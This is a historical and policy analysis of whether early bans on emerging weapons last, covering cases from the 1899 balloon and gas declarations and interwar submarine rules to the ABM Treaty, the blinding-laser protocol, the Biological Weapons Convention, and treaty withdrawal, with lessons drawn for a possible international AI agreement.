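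Britain and the United States had ratified the 1907 declaration, but it did not restrain them once they had bombers. In 1923 a member of parliament asked why Britain didn't follow the rule, at least against enemies without aircraft. The minister replied, according to Hansard (1923), that it applied only to wars in which every participant was a party, and that an enemy's lack of aircraft made no difference. In May 1942 a US War Department circular stated that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". This was legally correct because the Axis powers, France and the Soviet Union were not parties. But the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (UK Treaty Series, 1910) requires a country that wants to withdraw formally to notify the Netherlands in writing and wait a year. The United States has never given that notice.

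The third peace conference never met, so the declaration is still in force. In April 2026 Ted Richard, a US Air Force officer and lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that the United States should leave it. Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with cheap balloons that use satellite navigation to release their bombs, and in December 2025 its balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is a party to the declaration, but the United States and China are. It would apply to a war between only those two, provided that China's present government accepts a treaty signed by the Chinese empire.

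Richard recommends formal withdrawal so that the United States could use such balloons "without the risk of being cast as a scofflaw". This is his personal proposal, not government policy, but it is close to what the pessimists would predict, since nobody needed to withdraw for more than a century and he suggested it once the balloons worked. It also shows that breaking a forgotten rule can still have a small downside, since Richard thinks open violation would damage the country's reputation.

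### Gas in shells and cylinders

In the balloon debate of 1899, the Dutch delegate General den Beer Poortugael warned that armies might one day drop gas on troops from the air. The conference adopted a separate declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration had no end date, and any party could withdraw with a year's notice.

No army had gas shells in service. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to support the declaration banning them, partly because nobody knew what they would do. He also thought it illogical to object to gas while navies could still torpedo a ship at night and drown hundreds of men. France and Germany ratified the declaration in 1900.

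By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and Germany was short of shells. France had already tried tear gas, and Germany had fired shells containing irritants, both with little effect. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders. This would save shells and fall outside the wording of the declaration, which covered only projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and broke a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but had too few reserves nearby to exploit it.

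Some German commanders had opposed using chlorine. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria expected the Allies to copy the weapon and gain more from it, because the wind on that front usually blew towards the Germans. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months after the German attack, and Germany gained very little from its brief head start. Germany went ahead despite these objections, which shows that the prospect of quick imitation doesn't reliably deter a government that hopes for a breakthrough.

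### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules of the 1930s were not pre-emptive, because the states that accepted them already knew what submarines could do and what they were promising to give up. Germany first sank merchant ships without warning in 1915, then restricted the practice and resumed it in February 1917. That April its submarines destroyed more than 800,000 tons of shipping.

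Britain had the most to lose because it depended on seaborne trade and had a large surface fleet to protect it. In the introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy traces this interest back to 1805, when the inventor Robert Fulton blew up a ship to demonstrate his underwater weapons to the British prime minister, William Pitt. Earl St Vincent, an admiral, called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". After the First World War, Britain asked other countries to abolish the submarine.

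They refused, but they did agree to limit how submarines were used. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats far out at sea did not normally count as a place of safety. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no end date, and a protocol signed that November opened it to other countries. Germany joined within weeks, when it had few submarines and so gave up little. More than 40 states had joined by 1939.

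On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain had acted against orders, and Germany denied responsibility. But over the following months the German navy loosened its orders, first allowing attacks without warning on ships that used their radios, then on ships sailing without lights, and then on any ship clearly identified as an enemy. In August 1940 Germany declared the waters around Britain a zone in which it would sink ships on sight.

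Britain had meanwhile armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if possible, which made it more dangerous for a submarine to surface and give a warning. Because the rules didn't define a merchant vessel, Germany could also argue that these ships were taking part in the war and had lost their protection.

The United States went to war with Germany in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking ships without warning. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 protocol on submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had also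 ordered attacks without warning.

### Defences against missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, missile defences existed but were unlikely to stop a large attack. The Soviet Union had interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was building its own system, called Safeguard. Both governments had reason to think that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites, and the two countries later halved both numbers. The United States completed its one site in 1975 and closed it within months because it had decided the site wasn't worth running.

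The treaty also prohibited the parties from developing, testing or deploying defences that neither side yet had, namely those based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research into such defences, including lasers in space.

In October 1985 Reagan's officials announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The negotiators had attached a statement about future defences based on "other physical principles". Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded that the parties could develop and test such defences in space but not deploy them. The traditional reading also banned testing them there.

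Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected the new reading. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the new reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the stricter one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the administration's interpretation in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that relied on the looser reading, and the Clinton administration abandoned that reading in 1993.

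The Soviet Union broke the treaty outright by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had protested for years but stayed in the treaty.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in the 1990s, American officials began to worry about countries with a few missiles instead of thousands. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Missile defence became more attractive because it could work better against a small attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States has 100 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and fires four at every warhead. If the shots are independent, it has about a 94 per cent chance of stopping a given warhead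 and about a 72 per cent chance of stopping all five warheads in a five-warhead attack. If Russia launches 2,000 warheads, at least 1,900 get through even if every interceptor hits.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after Russia had refused to amend it. The treaty ended six months later. The interceptor that the United States planned to deploy had hit its target in three of five tests. There was little evidence that it would work in a real attack, but the government withdrew because it expected an advantage.

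### The four limits compared

| Limit | Expected military value at signing | What changed | Who left first, and how | Time from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | Very low | Steerable airships | No single state; the ban expired and five powers refused the new one | 6 years |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown; none in service | Trench warfare and a shell shortage | Germany, by using cylinders; both sides later fired gas shells | Nearly 16 years |
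| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | High, though Germany had few submarines in 1936 | War, and merchant ships that fought back | Germany, by open breach; the United States followed in 1941 | 9 years from 1930 |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Low against a large attack | Fewer missiles to stop, better interceptors | The United States, by lawful withdrawal | 30 years |

### Usefulness and the other explanations

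Royse concluded from the Hague conferences that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. He also cites exploding bullets, which states banned in 1868, when no army was using them against troops. The bullets proved useful against aircraft in the First World War, and a commission that drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 proposed allowing that use. Royse's rule would be circular if a weapon's effectiveness could be judged only by states' refusal to ban it. The 1907 airship case is not circular, because France and Germany had built and tested airships before they refused the new declaration.

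The other refusals in 1907 fit this pattern less well. Guatemala, Paraguay and Montenegro, for example, stayed out although they had no air power to protect. Royse cites a writer who thought that Japan would have accepted the ban if all the great powers had. Such states probably cared more about the weapon's usefulness to others than to themselves, since a ban that the leading air powers ignored would have given them little protection.

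The best rival explanation for why Britain and the United States did not observe the 1907 declaration is again that other powers had not joined it, but this doesn't explain everything. Richard notes that in the Second World War the United States generally followed treaties even when an enemy was not a party, but made an exception for this one. The Army had given another reason in its 1940 manual, which noted that only two great powers had ratified the declaration and added that the rule did not restrict "the use of modern military aircraft against armed forces or defended places". The United States could legally ignore the rule because other powers had not joined, but it chose to do so because bombing was valuable.

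Non-signatories explain even less about why the limits failed in the other wartime cases. The United States had never joined the gas declaration, so its entry into the war in 1917 released the other parties under the declaration's terms, but they had already been using gas for two years. The submarine rules failed even though nearly all the great naval powers had accepted them.

Vague wording affected how states broke their promises more than whether they broke them. The gas declaration's wording gave Germany an excuse in 1915. But in 1916 both sides began firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited, so tighter wording would probably not have stopped them for long. The US government found a loophole in the ABM Treaty but could not use it because Congress, allies and the treaty's own negotiators objected.

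The effect of war is harder to separate from the effect of usefulness. The gas declaration and the submarine rules limited how states could fight, so only a war could test them. War also makes a forbidden weapon more valuable and removes much of the reason to stay in an agreement, since a state that is already fighting its partners has little of their cooperation left to lose. But war alone does not seem to have been enough, because Germany fought for more than eight months before it released chlorine, and it did so when shells were short and Haber had offered a substitute. The submarine rules most strongly support the view that war ended the limit, because the United States abandoned them on its first day of fighting.

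War can't explain the end of the other two limits. The balloon ban lapsed in peacetime for most of its parties, and the ABM Treaty ended while Russia and the United States were on better terms than at any time in the Cold War. Good relations may have made U.S. withdrawal easier. Under the earlier exit model, the United States had less reason to fear an arms race with a poorer and friendlier Russia. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

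The ABM Treaty's history does not fit Gray's expectation that arms control would succeed or fail with the state of political relations. The treaty survived the hostility of the early 1980s and ended while relations were improving. A change of adversary explains its end better, but that explanation overlaps with the claim that the weapon had become useful, because the same interceptors were nearly worthless against Russia and possibly valuable against North Korea. The treaty limited American defences against every country's missiles, but only Russia gave anything in return.

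### Thirty years of restraint

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and was still in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. That record counts against the claim that limits collapse as soon as they begin to constrain the countries that signed them.

One explanation is that the treaty restricted little in practice until the late 1990s. The United States closed its only permitted site by choice in 1976, and the space lasers of the 1980s were far from ready. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to find out whether such weapons could work. On this account, the treaty became a practical constraint only when a limited defence looked feasible. The interceptor programme that the United States later deployed had its first successful test in October 1999, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal 26 months later.

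That account leaves out what happened in 1985. The Reagan administration expected a real advantage from defences in space and wanted the freedom to test them, so by its own judgement the technology was already militarily meaningful. The treaty still held, and Congress held the president to the strict reading of it. An Army experiment had also hit a mock warhead in 1984, so 1999 is a less obvious starting point than it looks. If the strain began in 1985, the treaty lasted 16 years under pressure from one of its two parties.

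The two dates support different versions of the pessimistic view. If the count starts in 1999, the ABM Treaty resembles the other three cases, in which states abandoned the limit within a few years of seeing how to benefit from the weapon, or as soon as war gave them the chance. How long a limit lasts would then depend mainly on how quickly the technology matures. If the count starts in 1985, domestic opposition and respect for the treaty's text delayed withdrawal by many years, and pessimists can claim only that states eventually abandon limits on useful weapons. The later date probably better reflects the state of the engineering, and the earlier one the politics, since governments in the 1980s had to decide without knowing how the research would turn out.

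A treaty that eventually fails can still have been worth signing. During the ABM Treaty's three decades, neither Washington nor Moscow had to build extra missiles to overcome a nationwide defence, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces. Some of the harm from the American withdrawal came later. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

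## Limits that have lasted and whether they were ever tested

Several limits on weapons have held for decades. As far as anyone knows, no party to the relevant treaties has put nuclear missiles on the seabed or in orbit, built a missile base in Antarctica, or equipped its soldiers with lasers meant to blind. Supporters of early agreements count these limits as successes. But a ban can also last because nobody wants what it forbids, so it matters most whether any party ever had a strong reason to break each one.

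### Blinding lasers before the ban

A laser needs little power to blind someone because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina. This concentrates the energy about 100,000 times, according to *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), a US Army legal opinion later published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Army's lawyers concluded that using such lasers against soldiers was lawful. They reasoned that shells and grenades also blind people, and often kill them, so a laser was the more humane weapon. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because an army could still lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank when using a laser to aim at the tank, but could not use the same laser against a soldier walking ten metres away.

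Few governments then wanted a ban. Sweden first proposed one in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Army's lawyers listed the later attempts, the last in 1988, and took the failure of those attempts as further evidence that the weapons were legal.

Seven years later the weapons were close to production. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them and describes at least five American prototypes. The United States had sent two types to the Gulf War but used neither. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines, advertising that it could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser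 that the Army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The full programme called for about 2,500.

The next day Secretary of Defense William Perry reversed American policy. He announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations to ban them. Six weeks later, on 13 October 1995, the first review conference of the CCW adopted the ban as the convention's fourth protocol.

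### Why governments changed their minds

American officers did not push hard for the weapon. Human Rights Watch cites a newspaper report that Perry found little support among them for blinding as a method of warfare. The laser also had practical faults. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a soldier firing it could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. The rifle-mounted model weighed 42 pounds and was expected to cost at least $85,000. No participant in the ICRC's expert meetings on battlefield lasers, held between 1989 and 1991, argued that the weapons were militarily essential.

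Governments also worried about who else would get blinding lasers. The ICRC told the conference that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. That was far below the price of the American model but plausible for mass production. Experts at ICRC meetings had predicted that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the prospect of the weapons spreading helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had them.

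The ICRC also campaigned publicly with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The European Parliament and the ministers of the Organization of African Unity called for a ban. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered on its own, because the campaigners were asking governments to give up something many of their officers could do without.

The same conference was also meant to strengthen the rules on landmines, but SIPRI records that it did not finish that task. Armies worldwide relied on mines, while hardly any had fielded a laser designed to blind. The delegates, voting rules and humanitarian arguments were much the same in both negotiations, so the difference in outcome is good evidence that states more easily give up weapons they do not yet use.

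### What the protocol forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It also bans transferring them to any state or armed group. It does not ban developing, making or storing them, and it provides for no inspections. Human Rights Watch had asked for a production ban and a verification system, but the protocol included neither.

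The ban covers only weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover lasers designed to attack people looking through binoculars or gunsights, although the optics focus the beam and make the injury worse. Perry had used the same phrase in his statement, and Human Rights Watch suspected that his officials had chosen it to protect existing American programmes.

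The Irish Treaty Series' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2009) also defines "permanent blindness" strictly, as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that leaves a person with less than 20/200 sight, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 sight has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what most people can see from 200 feet. A soldier who loses one eye but keeps normal sight in the other is not permanently blind under this definition.

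The protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people, but not lasers that kill them. States must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other lasers, but the protocol does not cover blinding that is incidental to a laser's legitimate military use. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* discusses a laser that the US Navy had mounted on the USS *Ponce* to burn aircraft and small boats. An admiral said that the Navy would not aim it directly at people, but the article points out that the law would have allowed the Navy to do so.

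### The record since 1995

The protocol on blinding laser weapons took effect on 30 July 1998 and had 109 parties by 2024, according to the United Nations. China joined in 1998 and the United States in 2009. The US Army had cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, even though its lawyers had argued a year earlier that a ban on blinding weapons would not affect it. The campaign for a ban therefore seems to have stopped at least one weapon that the final text might have allowed.

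Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic claimed in 2015 that blinding lasers had never been "produced or used in armed conflict". The claim about production is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's earlier report of prototypes and a Chinese model on sale. The claim about use is probably true of the years since the ban but doubtful before it. American intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and at least two Americans suffered laser injuries in the Gulf War. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes a US soldier who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder. The flash may have come from another rangefinder, and because he was using magnifying optics, the ban would not have covered even a weapon built to blind people using such optics.

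When the protocol banning blinding lasers took effect, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not yet reached the battlefield, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The ICRC's description leaves out the 1899 ban on gas shells, which also came before the weapon reached the battlefield but failed to prevent its use.

Armies have meanwhile adopted lasers that dazzle people without permanently blinding them. American troops in Iraq used them in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers shone from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two airmen's eyes, and in 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had used a laser to temporarily blind some of a boat's crew. China denied wrongdoing both times. Before the ban on blinding lasers, some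 specialists told the ICRC that no laser could be relied on only to dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at long range can blind someone much closer. Dazzlers give states most of what they wanted from blinding lasers, and a state that wanted a stronger effect could turn up the power and call the injuries accidental.

No party to the ban is known to have faced a battle that it could win only with blinding lasers. The ban probably stopped a small industry from growing, since the United States had a contractor and a purchase plan and China had a product and a sales brochure. That supports the argument for banning a weapon before it has defenders, but it provides little evidence of what states would have done if the weapon had turned out to be important.

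### The argument over autonomous weapons

In 2015, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic presented the laser protocol to diplomats as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. They found that critics in both debates feared the weapons would harm civilians and spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and thought they offended the principles of humanity and public conscience. The Martens Clause, a provision of several treaties on the laws of war, applies those principles wherever no specific rule exists. In both debates, some governments believed existing law was enough, and others worried that a ban would hold back useful technology. The laser protocol does not seem to have done so, because laser guidance and laser eye surgery both advanced after 1995.

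The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She accepts that the laser ban has been very successful but attributes its success to features that autonomous weapons lack. She combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts, another scholar of the laws of war, to identify twelve factors that make a ban more likely to work. Only one of them, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

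The right-hand column below summarises Crootof's 2015 judgements, including some from her longer article, *The Killer Robots Are Here*. The middle column combines her account with the history above.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Partly | No; they react faster than people and go where people would die |
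| Other weapons can do the same job | Yes, dazzling lasers | Often not |
| The weapon is familiar and its effects are understood | Yes | No |
| States have regulated it, or something like it, before | Only through general rules | No |
| It is unlikely to upset society or the military balance | Yes | No |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Yes, apart from prototypes | No |
| It causes needless injury | Yes, since dazzling would do | Not necessarily |
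| It can't be aimed at soldiers alone | No | No |
| It arouses public concern and campaigning | Yes | Yes |
| Enough states are committed to a ban | Yes, once American policy changed | No |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No agreed definition |
| Others can identify violations | Sometimes | Rarely |

The two sides disagree partly about what an autonomous weapon is. Human Rights Watch meant a machine that would choose its targets without meaningful human control, and said none existed yet. Crootof included any weapon able to select and attack targets independently. By that definition, several armies already had autonomous weapons, including missiles that find their own targets after launch. So a ban would have been pre-emptive only under Human Rights Watch's definition.

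The definition also affects what states would have to give up. Crootof points out that states might accept a ban on machines far more capable than any existing weapon, but such a ban would not restrict the weapons they were already buying. If the ban covered existing missiles and defensive guns, the armies that depend on them would refuse it. Diplomats in 1995 had an easier choice, because they could ban lasers built to blind while keeping those used for aiming, measuring or dazzling.

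Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic conceded that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could transform it. They concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more necessary. Crootof thinks this difference is why states would not agree to one. Both can be right, since a weapon's military importance may make a ban both more desirable and less likely. Crootof's point matters more for predicting whether states would keep a ban.

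### How much the factors explain

Crootof's score of one out of twelve seems more precise than it is. She derived her own eight factors mainly from nine historical cases, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and acknowledges that she doesn't say how much weight each factor deserves. With nearly as many factors as cases, many rules would fit the past perfectly, and we can't tell from history which one is right. "Enough states are committed" also comes close to restating the result. Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but a forecaster needs to know what produces it.

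In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) ask two questions about limiting a weapon. The first is whether states want a limit, given the weapon's military value and its horror. The second is whether a limit could work, which is more likely if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, states can see whether others comply, and few countries have to agree.

Their survey suggests that in wartime simple bans do better than rules for particular circumstances. "No gas" is easier to keep to than a rule that allows bombing in some places and not others. This may help explain why the submarine rules failed, since they allowed attacks on merchant ships but restricted how submarines could carry them out. Some bans depart from this pattern, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, whose drafters wrote complicated exceptions into the definitions. The laser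 protocol does much the same with the phrases "specifically designed" and "unenhanced vision".

Scharre and Lamberth also advise negotiators who want to ban a future weapon to describe its purpose rather than its technical details, which will soon be out of date. The laser protocol followed this approach and has needed no change as lasers improved. But a rule about purpose is easy to evade. The US Army insisted that its rifle-mounted laser was for destroying optical equipment and that any effect on people was secondary. Governments could similarly claim that an autonomous weapon was for defence against drones and that its ability to attack soldiers was secondary.

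All these scholars consider usefulness the most important factor, but it does not explain every case. Gas can force an enemy to fight in masks that make it hard to see and breathe, and Scharre and Lamberth say that far more states would use it if military value were all that mattered. Most refrain because of the suffering gas causes and because they fear their enemies would reply in kind. Neither reason applies strongly to autonomous weapons. The bullets these weapons fire cause ordinary wounds, and a state that expected its enemy to use autonomous weapons anyway would have little reason to hold back.

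### Antarctica, orbit, the seabed and the weather

Between 1959 and 1977, states agreed to keep certain weapons out of three places and not to use the environment as a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons to new places have succeeded only where the rule was clear and the weapons would have had little value there.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, and lets its main members inspect one another's stations at any time. States could accept these inspections because they had almost nothing there to hide. Antarctica is far from any likely target and very expensive to supply. The strongest motive for breaking the treaty was territorial, because Britain, Argentina and Chile claim overlapping parts of the continent. Britain and Argentina went to war in 1982 over islands farther north. The last Argentine post to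 surrender, on Southern Thule, lay only about 60 kilometres outside the treaty area, but neither side carried the fighting into it. This was a modest test, since neither had much to gain by fighting in Antarctica.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, they already had missiles that could reach their targets in about half an hour. A bomb in orbit would have been easy to track and would have passed over a given target only at certain times. But an orbital weapon could also approach the United States from the south and avoid radars that faced north, and the Soviet Union wanted that advantage. It got it by testing and then deploying a missile that sent its warhead into orbit but brought it down before it completed a full circuit. The United States accepted that this did not violate the treaty.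 The Soviet Union retired the system in the early 1980s.

The Outer Space Treaty may now face a harder test. In February 2024 the White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty if deployed, and American officials made clear they meant a nuclear weapon. Vladimir Putin denied intending to put nuclear weapons in space. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials have also linked the project to Cosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 and says it is using to test equipment under radiation.

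If the allegation is true, Russia has a clear motive. The United States and Ukraine rely on thousands of small satellites in low orbits, far too many to shoot down one at a time. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 crippled several satellites, and a similar explosion today could disable very large numbers. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, so Russia has a reason for restraint apart from the treaty. Building such a weapon on the ground is legal, so Russia would break the treaty only by launching it. Other governments might not know for certain that it had done so, because the treaty gives no one the right to inspect satellites before launch.

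The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. States had little reason to want them there, because submarines can carry the same missiles and also move and hide them. The treaty does not restrict the two underwater systems the superpowers valued most, which were submarines and the listening devices that the United States had laid on the seabed to track Soviet submarines.

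The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits its parties from manipulating the environment, for example by changing the weather, as a weapon against another party if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The United States had tried this in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, seeding clouds to increase rain and muddy enemy supply routes. Nobody could establish how much difference it made. No state has since shown that it can steer a storm or cause a drought on purpose, so no party has had to give up a weather weapon that it knew would work. Even a repeat of the American operation might be lawful if its effects were small and brief enough.

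### The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is different because a major party badly wanted the weapons it banned. For the United States, the 1972 convention confirmed President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up American biological weapons. Crootof cites the explanation that his government had judged them of limited military use.

In the Soviet Union, however, scientists persuaded leaders that the new techniques of genetic engineering could make diseases more dangerous and harder to treat. Some leaders also believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own work. In the early 1970s, as the convention was about to take effect, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The wider programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. They worked on plague, smallpox and strains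 of anthrax that antibiotics could not easily treat, and built factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove the charge, and the convention gave it no right to inspect the laboratory. A party could take a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

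The Soviet Union gained more by staying in the convention than it would have by leaving. Leaving would have revealed its weapons programme and might have led the United States to restart its own. By staying, it could continue its programme while the United States held back. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of when states cheat.

Supporters of early agreements can still argue that the convention had some effect, since the United States did not restart its programme even after Sverdlovsk and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war. But the Americans had little wish to resume, and Soviet commanders had to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation. The convention also made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave Western governments grounds to demand that Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin end it. Yeltsin ordered it closed in 1992, when the Cold War was over and Russia could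 barely pay for it. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies.

### What a real test would look like

Long-lived bans deserve less weight than their record suggests, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose states sign 100 early bans, and only ten are ever tested because the banned weapon becomes useful. If 90 per cent of the untested bans and 30 per cent of the tested ones last, seven of the ten tested bans fail. Early bans would still look very reliable to a historian who counted the survivors, because 84 of the 100 would last, 81 of them untested.

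The real sample is much smaller, and the selection effect is present throughout. The seabed and environmental bans required their parties to give up almost nothing, and the Antarctic ban required little more. The laser ban made states give up weapons they had begun to buy, though not ones they needed. The Soviet Union evaded the biological weapons ban when it wanted the weapons. These cases count against the broad claim that states never give up a weapon they have started to develop, but they don't show that a state will forgo one it expects to make a large difference in war.

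A real test would be the kind of counterexample described earlier, in which a state keeps to a ban even though it has a useful weapon within reach and little retaliation to fear. The state would also have to lack a permitted substitute, such as dazzlers for blinding lasers or submarines for seabed missiles. Outsiders would need enough access to know that the state was complying and not hiding its programme.

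Nerve gas in the Second World War comes close to a test of whether a limit lasts once a weapon is militarily useful. In 1925 states agreed not to use poison gas in war, and Germany ratified the agreement in 1929. German chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936. It was far deadlier than the gases of the previous war, and the Allies had nothing like it. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of nerve agent but never used any on the battlefield, even when it was losing the war. It seems to have held back mainly because it feared retaliation. The Allies had large stocks of older gases, and in 1943 an adviser told Hitler, wrongly, that they probably had nerve agents too. Scharre and Lamberth reach the same conclusion because Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use gas against enemies who could retaliate with gas.

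Russia's alleged satellite weapon could provide better evidence. Russia has relatively few satellites to lose and its enemy depends heavily on them, so the threat of retaliation in kind would deter it less than it deterred Germany. If archives one day show that Russia had a working weapon, that its generals asked to put it in orbit, and that its leaders refused because of the treaty, that would be the strongest evidence yet that early agreements can hold. If Russia launches the weapon, the ban will have lasted only while countries had little use for breaking it.

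## Whether withdrawal can be made slow and costly

The United States left the ABM Treaty by giving six months' notice and a reason that nobody had the power to reject. Negotiators can write stricter terms that require a longer wait, have other governments examine the reasons, stop a withdrawal from taking effect during a war, make a departing state give back what it gained as a member, or set penalties in advance. Whether such terms would keep a state in an AI agreement depends partly on how much it would lose by leaving even without them, and partly on who could enforce them.

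### How often states leave

Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded since 1945 had ever lost a member. Older treaties lost members more often, perhaps because they had gone out of date. Of those concluded in the first five years after the war, 14 per cent had lost at least one member.

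Many of these exits were routine, with governments leaving treaties that no longer mattered or replacing old conventions with revised ones. Helfer also left out bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, and withdrawal notices that governments retracted before they took effect. The figures therefore show that withdrawal is a normal part of treaty practice, but they are weak evidence of what a state does when a treaty covers a weapon.

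International organisations lose members less often. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. About 90 per cent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that did leave came back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

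They also find that states losing power are more likely to leave than states gaining it. A declining state will have less influence next year, so it does best to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait for better terms. Fearon's commitment problem concerns the rising state, which can't promise to show restraint toward its rivals later. Both problems could affect an AI agreement. If American developers were ahead but their lead was shrinking, Washington would have reason to threaten withdrawal while it still had the lead, and Beijing would have reason to stay in and ask for more later.

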